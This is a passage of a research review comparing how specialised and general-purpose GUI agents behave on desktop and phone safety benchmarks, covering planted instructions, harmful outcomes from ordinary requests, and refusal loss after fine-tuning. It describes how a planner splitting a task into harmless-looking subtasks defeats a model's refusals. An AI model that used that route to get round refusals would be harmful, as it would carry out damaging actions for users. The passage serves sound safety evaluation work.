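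Specialised models took five of the top six places, and general-purpose models took five of the bottom seven. Wu and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models understand text better and are therefore more likely to follow planted instructions, but they don't test this explanation.

The two families are much closer on average than in the ranking. The 13 specialised models chose the correct action 69.0% of the time and the nine general-purpose models 67.9%, while their rates of misled actions were 7.5% and 9.8%, respectively. Size also matters, since the bottom seven models all have eight billion parameters or fewer. The general-purpose group contains only Qwen models and GLM-4.5V, so the result doesn't extend to Claude, GPT or Gemini. The safety set has no harmful requests, so it can't measure whether models refuse misuse.

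### Harm from ordinary requests on desktops

Ding and colleagues built OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks with harmless instructions. Some tasks lead the agent to a deceptive website or email, and in others the work itself causes harm, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. Each agent tried every task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any run was harmful, so the reported rates are higher than single-run rates would be.

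The first test covered six specialised models and two Claude models. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) added results for three general-purpose Qwen models and for ComputerRL, a specialised agent.

| Model | Family | Tasks with a harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 73.0% |
| ComputerRL | Specialised | 86.0% |
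| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 89.3% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Specialised | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | General | 95.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 95.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Specialised | 97.7% |
| OpenCUA-32B | Specialised | 99.0% |

The clear gap is between Claude and the other models. In the first test, which ran each task three times, Claude Opus 4.5 refused about 48% of tasks all three times, while none of the six specialised models did this for any task. But the Qwen models, which are also general-purpose, caused harm about as often as the specialised ones, so being general-purpose isn't enough to make a model cautious.

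Frameworks often complete more ordinary tasks than a model alone, but putting Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one made it much less cautious. Its rate of harm rose from 73.0% alone to 92.7% when it operated the screen for a GPT-5 planner in CoAct-1. With Sonnet in both roles, the rate was 90.7%. Consistent refusals fell from about 25% of tasks to under 1%. CoAct-1 allowed up to 25 steps, compared with 15 for Sonnet alone, but the extra steps can't explain the drop in refusals.

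Ding and colleagues traced much of the change to how the planner divides the work. On 43 tasks that Sonnet had earlier refused, they replaced the user's instruction with CoAct-1's list of subtasks, and the rate of harm rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. A step such as "type the username" looks harmless without the rest of the plan. On another 80 tasks, the planner refused 15 when it had to write one broad subtask and five when it wrote many small ones.

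The same researchers ran both families on OS-Harm. Even with an added safety prompt, EvoCUA-8B caused harm in 37.3% of tasks and UI-TARS-1.5-7B in 40.7%, compared with 9.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 without one. On VPI-Bench, a test of planted instructions, UI-TARS had the lowest rate, at 19.2%, and Sonnet the highest, at 65.3%. But UI-TARS again had the safety prompt, and it may have failed at tasks that Sonnet could carry out. The OS-Harm comparison includes no open-weight general-purpose model, so it can't separate the effect of family from whatever Anthropic does to make Claude cautious.

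### A harmless twin for every task

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, control for inability by pairing each hazardous desktop task with a harmless version. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session. The session page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, but according to a separate record, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the harmless version, the water is at 32 °C. In another version, the hazard remains, but the user points it out in the instruction.

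| Model | Family | Harm, hazard only on screen | Harm, user states the hazard | Harmless version completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | Specialised | 82.2% | 71.6% | 98.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 45.8% | 50.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | General | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | General | 40.4% | 5.0% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K3 | General | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
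| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | General | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | General | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | General | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

Several of these scores look different alongside the results on the harmless versions of the tasks. UI-TARS caused much less harm than OpenCUA, but it also failed 40% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's near-perfect 0.2% at high effort is mostly due to unfinished runs, since it reached the step limit in 93% of the hazardous runs. At low effort, it completed most of the harmless tasks and still caused little harm, which is far better evidence of safety.

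When the hazard appeared only on the screen, Qwen3.8-Max did worse than either specialised model. The two families differed when the user stated the hazard. Every general-purpose model then caused harm in at most 22.0% of runs, while the warning had little effect on the specialised models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS. The general-purpose models received numbered screen elements and the specialised ones plain screenshots, but Qwen3.8-27B responded to warnings in nearly the same way with either input. The sample includes only two specialised models, both from 2025.

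### Phones

Chen and colleagues planted misleading instructions in 13 Android apps and ran six agents on 142 tasks. The specialised model MAI-UI-8B followed the instructions in 25.4% of tasks, compared with 40.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because MAI-UI failed before reaching the planted text in 53 tasks and Claude in only 22. Among the runs that reached it, the rates were 40.4% and 47.5%, a gap of only about one standard error.

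The specialised GUI-Owl-1.5-32B followed the text in 44.3% of the runs that reached it, Kimi K2.5 in 49.2% and Qwen3.5-397B in 51.6%. Only Gemini 3 Pro, at 66.9%, was clearly worse than the specialised models. Even this comparison may make weak agents look safer than they are, because they probably reached the text mostly in easier tasks.

Tang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting each test at the risky moment. Their benchmark, PhoneSafety, has 700 such moments from more than 130 apps, and the model chooses only the next action. The safe choice may be to refuse, ask the user, decline a permission or close a deceptive pop-up. The last column excludes replies that did nothing useful.

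| Model | Family | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe share of useful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | General | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| AutoGLM 9B | Specialised | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | General | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
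| MAI-UI 8B | Specialised | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | Specialised | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | Specialised | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM had the second-lowest rate of unsafe actions, but only because it did nothing useful 71.5% of the time. Across the eight models, success on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with doing something useful at the moments tested (*r* = 0.91), but only weakly with choosing safely when they did (*r* = 0.24).

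The specialised models' safety failures seem to come mostly from not stopping when they should. When the request was harmful, MAI-UI, MobileAgent and GELab-Zero took the safe action in at most 5.2% of cases and went along with the request in more than two thirds. They did better in 102 situations where both the safe and the unsafe action were clicks. In those, 65.0% to 80.0% of their useful actions were safe, close to Kimi's 73.4%.

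GELab-Zero 4B ranks third for safety in OS-SPEAR and last in PhoneSafety, partly because OS-SPEAR rewards a model for continuing its task despite a distraction, while many PhoneSafety cases require it to stop or ask.

MobileSafetyBench measures completion and refusal separately for low-risk and high-risk tasks, so it can identify an agent that refuses everything. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies these measures to agents built on models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are general-purpose, so comparing the two families would require testing GUI-trained models under the same conditions.

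Frameworks make the two families hard to compare on phones as well. *PhoneHarness* (2026) pairs each of two planners with either the specialised AutoGLM-Phone or the general-purpose Seed 2.0 Pro. With DeepSeek V4 as planner, the agent refused 80.0% of dangerous actions with AutoGLM-Phone and 86.7% with Seed. With HY3-preview as planner, it refused 90.0% with either. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 tasks, so the largest difference between the two GUI models would be two tasks.

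### Does training on agent tasks weaken refusals?

Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how GUI training changes the safety of a given base model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on successful desktop trajectories and tested it on OS-BLIND before and after. Success on OSWorld rose from 41.8% to 49.0%, and the share of OS-BLIND tasks without a harmful outcome rose from 5.0% to 6.7%. The training therefore didn't make the model more harmful, but that share was so low to begin with that it could barely have fallen. The result could be different for a model that often refuses, such as Claude.

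A comparison across papers weakly suggests the opposite. Qwen3-VL-8B avoided harm on 10.7% of OS-BLIND tasks, while EvoCUA-8B, which Meituan trained from it, did so on 6.0%. The difference is about two standard errors. EvoCUA is also the more capable agent, so its score may be lower only because it failed at fewer harmful tasks.

GUI training can also teach caution. When Kang and colleagues added 460 demonstrations of working safely around a hazard, avoidance on OS-BLIND rose only to 13.0%. Adding 81 examples of refusal raised it to 66.3%, with OSWorld success at 49.7%. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised OSWorld success to 54.2% and left avoidance at 64.3%, so further GUI training mostly preserved the caution. The jump of more than 50 points in avoidance must come mostly from changed behaviour, because the model did not lose much ability, although OS-BLIND also counts accidental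 failures as avoidance.

Training on conversations can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 lightweight fine-tunes of seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Data for narrow tasks mostly had little effect, although school mathematics problems raised compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points.

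GUI trajectories resemble both kinds of data because they are examples of instruction following in a narrow format, so these results don't predict the effect of GUI training. They also don't show the effect of training on other agent work, such as calling software functions or repairing code. That would need a separate comparison of models before and after training.

### What the usual baselines can support

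The first OS-BLIND comparison tests six open-weight GUI models and two Claude models, a typical set of baselines. It supports a conclusion about those eight systems in that set-up, but it can't show that GUI training removes caution, because the Claude models' caution may come from Anthropic's safety training. Without Kang and colleagues' Qwen results, a reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose models as a group are safer.

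Even comparing a GUI-trained model with its own base model can reveal a loss of caution only if the base model often refuses. Drawing conclusions about the two families requires testing models from several developers in each, including open-weight general-purpose models.

Results also vary with the kind of test, even on one platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of harm on desktops ranges from 9.0% on OS-Harm to 73.0% on OS-BLIND. Its rate on phones was 47.5% in Chen and colleagues' test, but that test consists entirely of planted instructions, so comparing this rate with the 9.0% on OS-Harm would be poor evidence that phones are more dangerous.

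Reasoning before each action reduced harm in Zhou and colleagues' desktop tests, in all four models that ran both with and without it. In the phone tests, Gemini 3 Flash followed planted instructions in 57.9% of runs with reasoning and 51.2% without. This difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the desktop benefit extends to phones.

Some safety papers don't compare agents. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests programs that detect unsafe behaviour on phones. It uses recorded attempts so that differences in the agents' abilities don't affect the results. The scores show which detector works better, but they aren't evidence about which family of agents is safer.
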